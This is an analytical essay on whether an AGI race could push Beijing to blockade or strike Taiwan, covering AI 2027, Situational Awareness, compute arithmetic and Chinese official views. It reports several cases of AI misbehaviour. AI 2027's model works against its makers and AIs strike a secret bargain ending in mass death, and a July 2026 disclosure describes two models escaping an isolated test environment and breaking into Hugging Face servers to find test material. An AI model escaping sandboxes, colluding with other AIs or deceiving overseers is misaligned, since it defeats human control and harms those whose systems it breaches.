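# Would an AGI Race Push Beijing Toward a Blockade or Strike on Taiwan?

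## What the AGI-race scenarios say about Taiwan

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people off the south-east coast of China. The Communist Party won the Chinese civil war in 1949 and founded the People's Republic on the mainland, while the defeated government withdrew to the island. The People's Republic has never ruled Taiwan, but it claims the island as its territory and refuses to rule out taking it by force. The United States has no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan, but it sells the island weapons and has long left open whether it would fight.

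Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from Taiwan. American companies such as Nvidia design them, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory dies into one finished chip. The chips provide the processing power, or compute, that developers use to train and run AI systems. Analysts often measure compute in equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100. Some Taiwanese politicians call the industry a "silicon shield", reasoning that a war would cut off everyone's supply, including China's.

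Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls, revised repeatedly, to keep the most capable of these chips and much of the machinery for making them out of China. Chinese developers work with weaker or smuggled chips and with what Chinese factories can produce, while their American rivals order from TSMC.

Some writers on AI connect this arrangement with the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. They expect AGI to be followed by superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all such tasks. If these systems bring decisive power and the United States is pulling away, Beijing might use force to deprive America of its chips before the lead becomes permanent. That would be a preventive attack, one made to stop a rival from becoming stronger when the rival is not about to attack.

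- Quarantine: coast guard or customs vessels inspect and divert shipping, short of a declared blockade.
- Blockade: military forces close Taiwan's ports and airspace.
- Strike: missiles, aircraft or saboteurs hit targets in Taiwan, such as chip factories, and no troops land.
- Invasion: troops land to take and hold the island.

Three texts from 2024 and 2025 did much to spread the fear that an AGI race would push Beijing toward a blockade or strike on Taiwan, but readers often attribute claims to them that they don't contain.

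### A coincidence of dates

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the geopolitics chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that whoever leads on superintelligence will hold a decisive military advantage. His model is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead destroyed a large Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 troops. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect, because automated research would produce decades of military progress in that time. If he is right, the side that falls behind has a reason to act early.

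*Situational Awareness* mentions Taiwan in a few lines near the end. Aschenbrenner notes an "eerie convergence" between forecasts of AGI by about 2027 and Taiwan watchers' estimates that China would be ready to invade by the same year. He compares Taiwan's position to that of Berlin in 1960 if most of the world's uranium had been there. He sees a real chance that the last stage of the AGI race will take place during a world war.

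This remark is about timing, and the two dates have separate origins. In 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Chinese Communist Party made 2027, the centenary of its army, a target for military modernisation. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in early 2023 that Xi Jinping had told the army to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this did not amount to a decision to invade. The coincidence gives Beijing no new reason to start a crisis, though it could make one worse, since each side may misread the other's moves. The Berlin image is misleading as a reason because an army can capture uranium and use it, whereas a chip factory that depends on foreign machines, materials and engineers is a much poorer prize. The fear is that Beijing would act to deny America the chips rather than to capture them.

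Aschenbrenner also warns that the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous". He explains in a footnote that states will want to disable a rival's superintelligence clusters, the huge datacentres that train and run the systems, before the leader gains a physical advantage that nobody can overcome. The attacker could be any state in the race. In the chapter, he never depicts Beijing deciding to attack Taiwan to slow American AI.

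If he was right about China's prospects, Beijing would have less need for such an attack. He thought Chinese factories could make adequate AI chips on an older process, and he put Huawei's product at only two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the money. He also expected China to build power stations faster than America and to steal the algorithms it lacked. He wanted Washington to offer China a deal once an American victory looked certain, partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage.

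### A debate in Beijing that ends without an attack

In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario intended as a forecast, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) depict Chinese leaders considering an attack on Taiwan. The scenario follows two invented companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, as both approach superintelligence. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, drawing on trend extrapolation, interviews and tabletop exercises, and they concede that much of it is guesswork. They also warn that the scenario is less well grounded after 2026, the period that contains most of its passages on Taiwan.

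In AI 2027, China holds about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute by mid-2026. Its own chips trail the best by about three years, and DeepCent trails OpenBrain by about six months. The General Secretary, until then suspicious of software companies, begins to nationalise AI research and sets up a vast datacentre at a nuclear power plant. Other Party members "discuss extreme measures to neutralize the West's chip advantage", namely a blockade of Taiwan or a full invasion. The passage ends there, and in the next paragraph Chinese intelligence agencies instead prepare to steal OpenBrain's model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. A war over Taiwan would also cut into China's own chip supply, which complicates the hawks' case. According to a footnote, a little under half of the compute China adds in the year to mid-2026 comes from smuggled or legally imported chips.

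The theft succeeds in February 2027. The American President responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because China has isolated its main datacentre from outside networks. Both governments then move military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious. The dispute at that point is over theft and sabotage, and neither side uses its forces.

In AI 2027, AI does most of the AI research on both sides by August 2027, and small differences in speed compound. China has 10% of the world's compute, while OpenBrain alone has 20% and all American companies together have 70%. AI speeds up research 10-fold at China's DeepCent and 25-fold at OpenBrain. Hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan because TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips. Doves would rather try again to steal OpenBrain's model weights, perhaps by getting people inside a datacentre. Chinese diplomats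 also explore an arms control treaty, without success. The White House asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese datacentres.

OpenBrain's newest model then shows signs of working against its makers, and the story splits into two versions. An oversight committee votes six to four to carry on in one version, and by the same margin to slow down in the other.

In the version where OpenBrain races ahead, DeepCent is three months behind by November 2027. The General Secretary understands that advanced AI could let the United States bring about regime change in China, and he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. The President refuses. No attack on Taiwan follows, which suggests that the fear of one is not the scenario's own prediction. Instead, both countries build up armies of drones and robots, the two sides' AIs strike a secret bargain, and in 2030 their jointly designed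 successor kills almost everyone.

The slowdown ending comes closer to war. By December 2027 the American government has concentrated half the world's compute in OpenBrain, five times what DeepCent has. Chinese leaders want a mutual slowdown and consider going to war if they cannot get one. AI 2027 adds that China was "prepping to invade Taiwan anyway". Diplomats debate options ranging from war to a joint international project, but no one acts. Beijing makes vague threats in early 2028, and a treaty in July settles the dispute. China does not attack Taiwan in either ending.

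That restraint is weak evidence of what Beijing would actually do. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not explain why the hawks lose the argument, and they mention having explored many other branches. A story in which war broke out in August 2027 might never have reached their main subject, the control of superintelligence. They do state the hawks' reasoning plainly, which is that America leads because it has more compute, and most of that compute comes from Taiwan.

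The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have since moved both later and earlier. In a November 2025 note, Kokotajlo and colleagues stressed that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly again.

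The largest change came in November 2026. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used those figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They use the term for roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.

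These revisions concern the speed of AI research, but they matter for Taiwan because they move the scenario's critical year back to 2027, the year by which Xi wants his army ready. Aschenbrenner had noticed this coincidence, but the two dates matched less closely while the forecasts pointed to 2028 and 2029.

### Dependence on Taiwan and the question of motive

The boldest claim about what an attack would achieve comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 policy paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (a co-founder of the data company Scale AI). The paper describes reliance on Taiwan for high-end AI chips as a strategic vulnerability. It says an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's, and could reverse the West's chip advantage, give China a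 decisive lead in AI and perhaps leave it as the world's single dominant power. The paper extends this warning to a blockade. It recommends building advanced chip factories in Western countries and covering the extra cost with subsidies.

The support for this asymmetry is thin. It is mainly a claim that China invests as much in its chip industry every year as the CHIPS Act, the American subsidy law of 2022, provides in total. The source cited for that claim is a Reuters report about one state fund of $47.5 billion. Spending on that scale shows intent, but not how many good AI chips Chinese factories can make.

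Even if the asymmetry is real, it is a consequence of war and gives Beijing no reason to start one. Chinese leaders might order an invasion for the old reasons of territory and national unity and gain a lead in AI as a by-product. Hendrycks and colleagues report that many analysts see a double-digit probability of an invasion within a decade, but they do not suggest that AI would be the cause. Beijing's motive hardly matters to their argument, which is addressed to Western governments, because a factory in Arizona is a useful backup whatever starts the war.

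A different chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy* does give a motive. It argues that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI and will sabotage any rival's bid for dominance, a deterrence regime it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The methods it discusses are mostly hacking and the use of insiders, with attacks on datacentres at the extreme. It mentions chip factories once, in a list of things that insiders might tamper with. Read together, this chapter and the one on Taiwan suggest the full fear, that Beijing cannot tolerate the American lead and could end it by acting against Taiwan, but the paper does not make that connection.

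The three texts are also not independent of one another. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aschenbrenner as an example of aggressive calls for a strategic monopoly. Kokotajlo and colleagues refer readers to Hendrycks and colleagues' paper on MAIM at the point in their scenario where China considers war.

### Three premises

None of these papers makes the full argument that an AGI race would push Beijing into using force against Taiwan. Three things would have to be true for that to happen.

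1. A cut-off would work. The loss of Taiwan's chips would have to slow American AI more than Chinese AI, and soon enough to matter. A blockade stops new deliveries and leaves existing datacentres running. In *AI 2027* the hawks make their case when American companies already hold 70% of the world's compute and superintelligence is about four months away.
2. Beijing believes it is losing something decisive. The belief has to be Beijing's own, and it has to be about more than market share or prestige. Aschenbrenner writes of what will follow "if and when" the Party wakes up to AGI, which implies that in 2024 it had not. Kokotajlo and colleagues place the awakening in mid-2026 because their plot needs one.
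3. Force beats the alternatives. Beijing could also steal model weights, smuggle chips, build its own, sabotage datacentres, bargain for a pause or simply accept second place for a while. The fictional leadership of *AI 2027* tries theft and bargaining and never gets as far as a blockade.

All three have to hold together, and they concern only the extra pressure an AGI race would put on Beijing to act. Beijing wanted Taiwan long before anyone there worried about AGI, and a war could begin over a declaration of independence or a collision at sea. A high probability of invasion is therefore weak evidence that an AGI race would push Beijing to attack. A wide American lead in AI is also weak evidence, unless Beijing sees that lead as decisive and thinks attacking Taiwan is the best way to close it.

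## How far losing Taiwan's chips would slow American and Chinese AI

A cut-off would slow the growth of American compute, but chips already installed would keep running. Those chips offer less protection than it might seem, because most of their computing power is new. *AI chips*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, shows the computing power of chips sold each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. When a total grows at that pace, about 60% of it is less than a year old.

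Beijing's actions would determine how much of the chip supply stops and for how long. A quarantine would mostly cause delay. Coast guard vessels can divert ships, but finished chips are light and valuable enough to leave by air, so the first shortages would probably be of the fuel and chemicals that Taiwan's factories import. A blockade would also stop chip exports. TSMC could keep making and storing chips while its power and materials lasted, then ship them when the blockade ended, so part of the loss would be temporary.

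A strike or an invasion could destroy the factories, and the loss would outlast the war. Estimates of the recovery time vary widely. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report estimating that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion suggesting that world microprocessor production would stay at early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. The post predicts that a shooting war would destroy much of the industry, and that China probably could not win over TSMC's engineers or train replacements.

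### What each side could still get

TSMC's exact share of American AI chips is uncertain. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, put the company at about 90% of its market. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) more cautiously attributes "the majority" of the chips in American datacentres to one Taiwanese foundry. Insurance Journal (2026) gives a lower figure, 62%, for Taiwan's share of the world's most advanced logic chips, but this covers all uses, not only AI. Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, judged that only TSMC was producing at the scale and precision that frontier AI requires.

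TSMC's site in Arizona is the main American alternative. Its first factory makes chips on a 4-nanometre process (smaller numbers denote newer, denser processes) and was increasing its output in July 2026, according to Monica Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). The second was due to receive its machines at the end of the year, and TSMC is targeting 3-nanometre production there for the second half of 2027. Nvidia's newest chips, the Rubin generation, need that process, so until then Arizona can make only older Nvidia chips. TSMC broke ground on a fifth factory on December 4, as part of a $265 billion plan, but GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) notes that it has no public production date.

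Arizona's weak point is packaging. In 2025 Dean expected packaging and memory to limit AI chip supply, and thought a shortage of wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits, very unlikely before 2028. AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023. Washington could therefore get a useful number of AI wafers by reassigning an Arizona factory from other customers, such as Apple, which takes 100 million chips a year from the site according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). Without packaging nearby, those wafers would have to go to Taiwan for finishing, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick pointed out. TSMC has since signed a ten-year agreement with the American packaging company Amkor to expand capacity in Arizona. Joseph Chen's *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (2026) described the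 deal as a step toward a more complete supply chain in the United States. TSMC also plans packaging plants of its own, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026). Until such plants run at scale, a cut-off in Taiwan would also stop much of Arizona's AI production.

China's own factories are further behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, compared with 23 million from Nvidia. Even that output depends on foreign parts. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) attributes a large breach of the export controls to TSMC's lack of basic due diligence. About a third of the chips Huawei is making in 2026 use stockpiled or smuggled memory, and Epoch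 expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei would reach about one million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses more generous assumptions about Huawei's factories and still puts its output at 2% of Nvidia's in 2027.

These differences in supply have produced a similar gap in how much AI compute each country has. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at only about 5% at the end of 2025, but it leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by then, about a third of China's AI compute.

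### A worked example from AI 2027

This example takes its assumptions from *AI 2027*, whose American and Chinese shares of compute for August 2027 are close to today's. The United States has 70 units of compute and China has 10, and both stocks would normally grow 2.25-fold a year. If Taiwan's chips are cut off, the United States loses 80% of its new supply, roughly the share that TSMC makes in the scenario.

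If a stock would normally grow by a factor *g* each year but only a fraction *s* of the new supply arrives, it reaches 1 + *s*(*g*ⁿ − 1) times its original size after *n* years. Here the United States starts with 70 units and China with 10, and both stocks would normally grow by a factor of 2.25 each year. If the United States receives only 20% of its normal new supply while China's growth continues, the United States has 87.5 units after one year and China has 22.5, so the ratio falls from 7:1 to 3.9:1. After three years the United States has about 215 units and China 114, or 1.9:1.

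This assumes that China loses none of its chip supply. But Kokotajlo and colleagues put the share of China's new chips that are smuggled or imported at 47%. If a war ended both the smuggling and the imports, the gap would close much more slowly.

| Length of cut-off | Chinese supply unharmed | China loses 47% of new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 5.7:1 | 6.4:1 |
| One year | 3.9:1 | 5.3:1 |
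| Three years | 1.9:1 | 3.3:1 |

The four-month row matters because the hawks in *AI 2027* have about that long before superintelligence arrives. A blockade at that point would leave the United States with more than five times China's compute. On these assumptions, China would never overtake the United States, however long the cut-off lasted, because China would add chips faster only if the United States lost more than six-sevenths of its new supply.

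The assumed growth rate has been fairly accurate so far. Dean projected a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Stanford HAI has since counted 17.1 million. Growth has been a little faster than the assumed 2.25-fold, and Epoch puts the latest annual increase in capacity at 2.6-fold, but this pace may not last three more years. *Compute Forecast*, part of another AI scenario called Europe 2031, projects that shortages of chipmaking equipment will cut annual growth to 1.25-fold by 2031. Slower growth would make a cut-off less damaging, since there would be fewer new chips to lose.

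### The same sum with current figures

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the recent world stock at around 20 million H100-equivalents. If that stock grew 2.5-fold, it would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026, and Epoch's figures for each country's share would give the United States 36 million and China 5 million. Starting from these numbers barely changes the example's result if everything else stays the same. The ratio of American to Chinese compute falls from 7.2:1 to 3.7:1 after one year and 1.8:1 after three.

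Only the assumption about China fails. To keep growing 2.5-fold a year, China would have to add some 73 million H100-equivalents in three years, and its factories can make only a small fraction of that. The right-hand column of the next table instead assumes China adds 2 million a year, twice Epoch's estimate for Huawei in 2028, to allow for other Chinese designers and for chips with simpler memory. The lower rows allow for heavier American losses, which are likely at first because Arizona's chip factories still depend on packaging in Taiwan.

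| American loss of new supply | Ratio after three years if China grows 2.5-fold a year | Ratio after three years if China adds 2 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.8:1 | 13:1 |
| 95% | 0.8:1 | 5.7:1 |
| 100% | 0.5:1 | 3.3:1 |

With realistic Chinese production, the American lead in compute shrinks only if the United States loses more than about 92% of its new chips. If it loses 80%, the lead almost doubles. Even if it lost all its new chips for three years, the United States would still have more than three times China's compute. The comparison overstates China's position because Huawei's software is immature. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with Huawei's engineers on site, failed, and went back to Nvidia's.

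This is hard to reconcile with the warning in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an invasion could give China a decisive lead in AI. For the next few years, China will lack the factories to exploit a pause. A total cut-off would still hold American compute at 36 million H100-equivalents, whereas three more years of growth at the current rate would take it past 500 million. Force against Taiwan could therefore delay American AI by years, if American developers still needed those years, but it is a poor way to overtake them. Most AI compute serves users other than the frontier labs, as the title of Epoch's report on those labs indicates, so Washington could reduce the delay by transferring some of it to the leading developers in an emergency.

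### From shield to target

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, researchers at two policy institutes in Washington, made the most direct case that chips give Beijing a reason to attack. They argue that export controls have weakened the silicon shield, because China now has less to lose from a disruption in Taiwan, while the American lead in AI still depends on the island's factories. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the lead was about to become permanent, they might see taking Taiwan as a way to both achieve unification and level the competition in AI.

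They also argue that Beijing has a reason to act soon, because an attack would no longer do much harm to American AI once TSMC's American plants can work independently of Taiwan. They thought the plants unlikely to reach that point before 2030, which leaves Beijing a "shrinking window of opportunity". But they claim only that the AI race adds an incentive. They insist that Taiwan is above all a political question for the Communist Party and that politics will outweigh chips in any decision.

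Events since August 2025 support their date. TSMC has raised its commitment from the roughly $100 billion they cited to $265 billion, but most of the money is for factories that will not produce anything for years. The third Arizona factory will not get its machines until September 2027. Nvidia expects to move by 2028 to a still newer process, which TSMC has not yet put into production anywhere, and the Arizona factories will again have to catch up.

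The longer Beijing waits, the less an attack would help China catch up, more because the American stock of chips is growing than because of production in Arizona. Suppose an attack at the end of 2026 stopped every new American chip for four years. Epoch's most optimistic case for Huawei is 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, and 15 million that year would cut the American lead to about 1.4:1. If Beijing waited until the end of 2029, the American stock would be perhaps 270 million, even with growth slowing to 1.5-fold by then, and 15 million chips a year would barely narrow the gap. The early attack is the best case for their argument, but it works only if Arizona, Intel and every other supplier deliver nothing for four years.

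The newsletter piece *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* describes the opposite risk, that China might stop depending on Taiwan's factories well before the United States does. The United States would then become more vulnerable over time. Huawei's dependence on memory makes Chinese independence from Taiwan's factories unlikely before 2030, though China's memory makers are expanding quickly.

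The other half of the argument, that export controls have left China with little to lose, was already overstated when Powers-Riggs and Bresnick made it. Smuggled chips alone made up a large part of China's stock. China's wider economy also depends on imported chips, and Epoch estimates that the country is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks, including one that begins in Taiwan.

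American policy has since moved in both directions. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began allowing case-by-case sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, a more capable version of the H100. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. Sales on that scale would have given China a new stake in TSMC's output. Instead, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

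Chinese labs could still rent Nvidia chips in datacentres abroad. Dean guessed in 2025 that China used about half of the compute owned outside the United States and China, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore. This gave China another reason to avoid war, because the foreign owners could cut off access as soon as a crisis began. On November 19, 2026, the United States acted to restrict this access. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that advanced chips now need a licence if they go into datacentres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access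 entirely. The rule should widen the American lead. It also reduces what China would lose by attacking Taiwan, which makes Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's argument somewhat stronger than when they published it.

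## Whether Beijing thinks it is losing a race to AGI

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's argument works only if Chinese leaders believe that AGI is near, that it brings decisive power, and that the United States will reach it too far ahead for China to recover. They could believe all this even if China were not racing to build AGI. A government with no AGI project of its own might find an American one more alarming, because it could not hope to win.

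There is little direct evidence of whether China's leaders think they are losing a race to AGI. The Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body, meets in private, and state media publish only short, carefully worded summaries. Chinese companies and scholars speak more freely, but they do not decide whether China goes to war.

### What the leadership has said

Xi chaired a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, the first since 2018. According to a summary by the state news agency Xinhua, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he called AI a strategic technology and told officials to "face disparities head-on", which comes close to admitting that China was behind. He wanted China to master high-end chips and basic software and to use AI widely in industry and science. He also warned of "unprecedented risks". The summary does not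 mention AGI or superintelligence.

Specialists writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of short commentaries, disagreed about the session. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that Beijing expects to win the competition through adoption. She noted that since the release of ChatGPT, the government had worked on market reform and on access to compute and data rather than putting its main resources behind chosen AGI companies. Helen Toner of Georgetown University pointed out that the invited lecturer specialized in computer vision and pattern recognition, which suggested little special interest in AGI. But she called the summary only a brief glimpse of the Party's thinking.

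Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute read the same text as a sign of alarm, describing a growing sense in Beijing that the United States means to race to AGI, gain a decisive advantage over China and use it. He thought Chinese leaders probably see falling behind in AI as an existential threat. Leaders would need to believe something close to this to launch a preventive attack, but Triolo infers the belief largely from Xi's demand for Chinese chips, which American export controls would explain equally well. Loke's evidence is stronger because it concerns where the state puts its resources, and leaders would find it harder to hide a crash programme than their opinions.

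The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports her. In *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), China's cabinet, the State Council, promotes AI in almost every industry and part of society. CGTN's *China unveils roadmap for AI integration across the economy* (2025) gives the targets as more than 70% adoption of smart terminals by 2027 and 90% by 2030, with a further stage ending in 2035. The South China Morning Post observed that the directive stops short of pursuing AGI. If China's leaders expected superintelligence to settle the contest in 2027, they would have little reason to center their main AI targets on smart terminals.

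The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature passed in March 2026, uses a Chinese phrase that can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", a system useful for many tasks. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* translates the passage as a call to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But the phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017, and the Politburo had used it in April 2023.

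Even on the stronger translation, the plan gives AGI less than half a sentence in about 140 pages. The newsletter *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* found that much of the plan's AI material repeats AI Plus almost word for word, and took the brief reference to AGI to mean that Beijing still cares more about near-term uses. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the plan promises "extraordinary measures" to make China a leader in AI and other technologies. But many researchers noticed the plan's confidence, including Meicen Sun, who recalled that five years earlier China's science policymakers had still felt they were catching up. Official plans are meant to sound confident, so the plan's tone is only modest evidence that Beijing does not feel it is losing.

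Xi kept to the same themes when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. His *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026) recommended openness, security, respect for different cultures and global governance. None of these four recommendations mentions AGI or a race. He called AI "a trusted tool for humanity" that must always remain under human control, and said no country should develop it alone. He also asked states not to stretch the idea of national security too far in AI, an apparent complaint about American export controls.

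The military goals in the Five-Year Plan are also narrower than AGI. Janes, the defence publisher, describes a shift to "intelligentised" warfare, built on AI, autonomous systems and networked information. Older military writing gives more cause for concern. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, which found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power. If they still think this way, they would see a breakthrough at Anthropic or OpenAI as a breakthrough by the Pentagon, even if the company and the government were on bad terms.

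### What companies and scholars say

Chinese companies talk about AGI much more readily than Chinese officials do. In September 2025, Alibaba presented a "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence". Perlo (2025), in *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, saw this as a shift in China's approach. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI "now appears to be a certainty" and is only a starting point, as quoted in the newsletter *While US Is Chasing AGI, China is Building ASI (aka AI Plus)*. Alibaba also had a financial interest in such claims, and its share price rose to historic levels after the speech.

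By mid-2026 the companies had moved on to recursive self-improvement, using AI to help build better AI. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic, which had said its Mythos model was edging closer to self-improvement. In November the blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported that the Chinese lab Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", while Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

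The distinction between AGI and superintelligence matters because the race texts predict that decisive military power will come from superintelligence. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences makes a similar distinction, describing AGI as an information-processing tool with broad uses and superintelligence as something like a living being that people may be unable to understand or control. A leader who thought this way could want AGI for the economy without believing that either country could safely win a race to superintelligence.

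Party journals also publish frank accounts of China's weaknesses. In June 2026 *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a journal from the publisher of the Party's theory magazine *Qiushi*, carried an article by Yang Jianlei in a collection titled *The Stronger AI Becomes, What Do We Need More?* (2026). Yang admits that China still depends on others for advanced training chips and that its researchers are better at following existing lines of research than at starting new ones. He wants China to use its strengths in electricity, manufacturing and data, and to abandon the Western habit of piling up ever more chips and power. He accepts that China trails on the American path but denies that this path leads to victory, because he thinks competition is already moving from model size to practical use, where China does well.

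Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, goes further and expects America's "AI bubble" to burst. If Xi agreed, it would make sense for him to wait. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that scholars influence Chinese policy. But Party journals select what they print, so their articles show which opinions are acceptable in public, and leaders may hold others in private.

### Whether 2026 has changed minds

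Aschenbrenner expected the Party to wake up to AGI as capabilities grew, so official silence before then fits his prediction and would not reassure him. The leadership's attention can shift quickly. DeepSeek released impressive models in December 2024 and January 2025, and the Politburo held its study session in April. ChinaTalk considers DeepSeek the obvious reason for the session.

The events of 2026 were larger and favour the United States. The AI-driven acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic could compound and widen the American lead. Washington restricted China's access to chips in foreign datacentres on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Chinese leaders who considered both the METR estimate and Moonshot's reported fear of longer gaps between releases could reasonably conclude that the American lead is growing.

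So far, though, Chinese commentary on these advances has focused mainly on loss of control. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated cybersecurity test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to look for material about the test. In *Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?*, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong Yan (2026) compared the models to a student who leaves the exam room to search the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong blamed America's market-led approach and lack of attention to safety, and recommended better governance but explicitly rejected giving up AI.

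In September three Anthropic researchers warned that AI out of human control could destroy humanity within the decade. The nationalist newspaper *Global Times* reported the warning, and *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) includes a translation of its report. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the same dangers.

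Other official reactions are more suspicious of the United States. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has called for stronger AI security, and that the authorities see closed American models, including Mythos, as a national security risk. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) says Beijing has dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. Such suspicion could make a negotiated slowdown harder to reach, though a leadership sure it was losing would have reason to welcome one.

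The strongest sign of change came from *Qiushi* on November 16. jacquesthibs reports that the magazine warned that an "intelligence explosion" might produce AI whose aims conflict with what people want and which endangers humanity's existence. According to Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, no Chinese publication of its standing had written about existential risk in stronger terms. The article may reflect only the magazine's own view, and it does not call for a slowdown. Trump met Xi three days later and said afterward that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's record of the meeting gives little detail.

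Chinese leaders may therefore be starting to believe that very powerful AI is near, but nothing in the public record suggests they expect it to give America permanent dominance. Fear of losing control of AI could still lead to conflict. If Beijing came to believe that an American company was about to build something that could kill everyone, it would have a reason to stop the company even if it did not care who won the race.

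Chinese reactions to the race texts are also mostly about technology and safety. *Existential Risk and Frontier AI Research* (Yu, 2026), an August column on the financial site Sina, treated *Situational Awareness* as a forecast broadly on track, with safety lagging badly. Yu repeated its picture of a national technology competition but described the danger as one to humanity. Chinese coverage of *AI 2027* seems often to have left out DeepCent and the rivalry with America. Censorship could explain that as easily as lack of interest.

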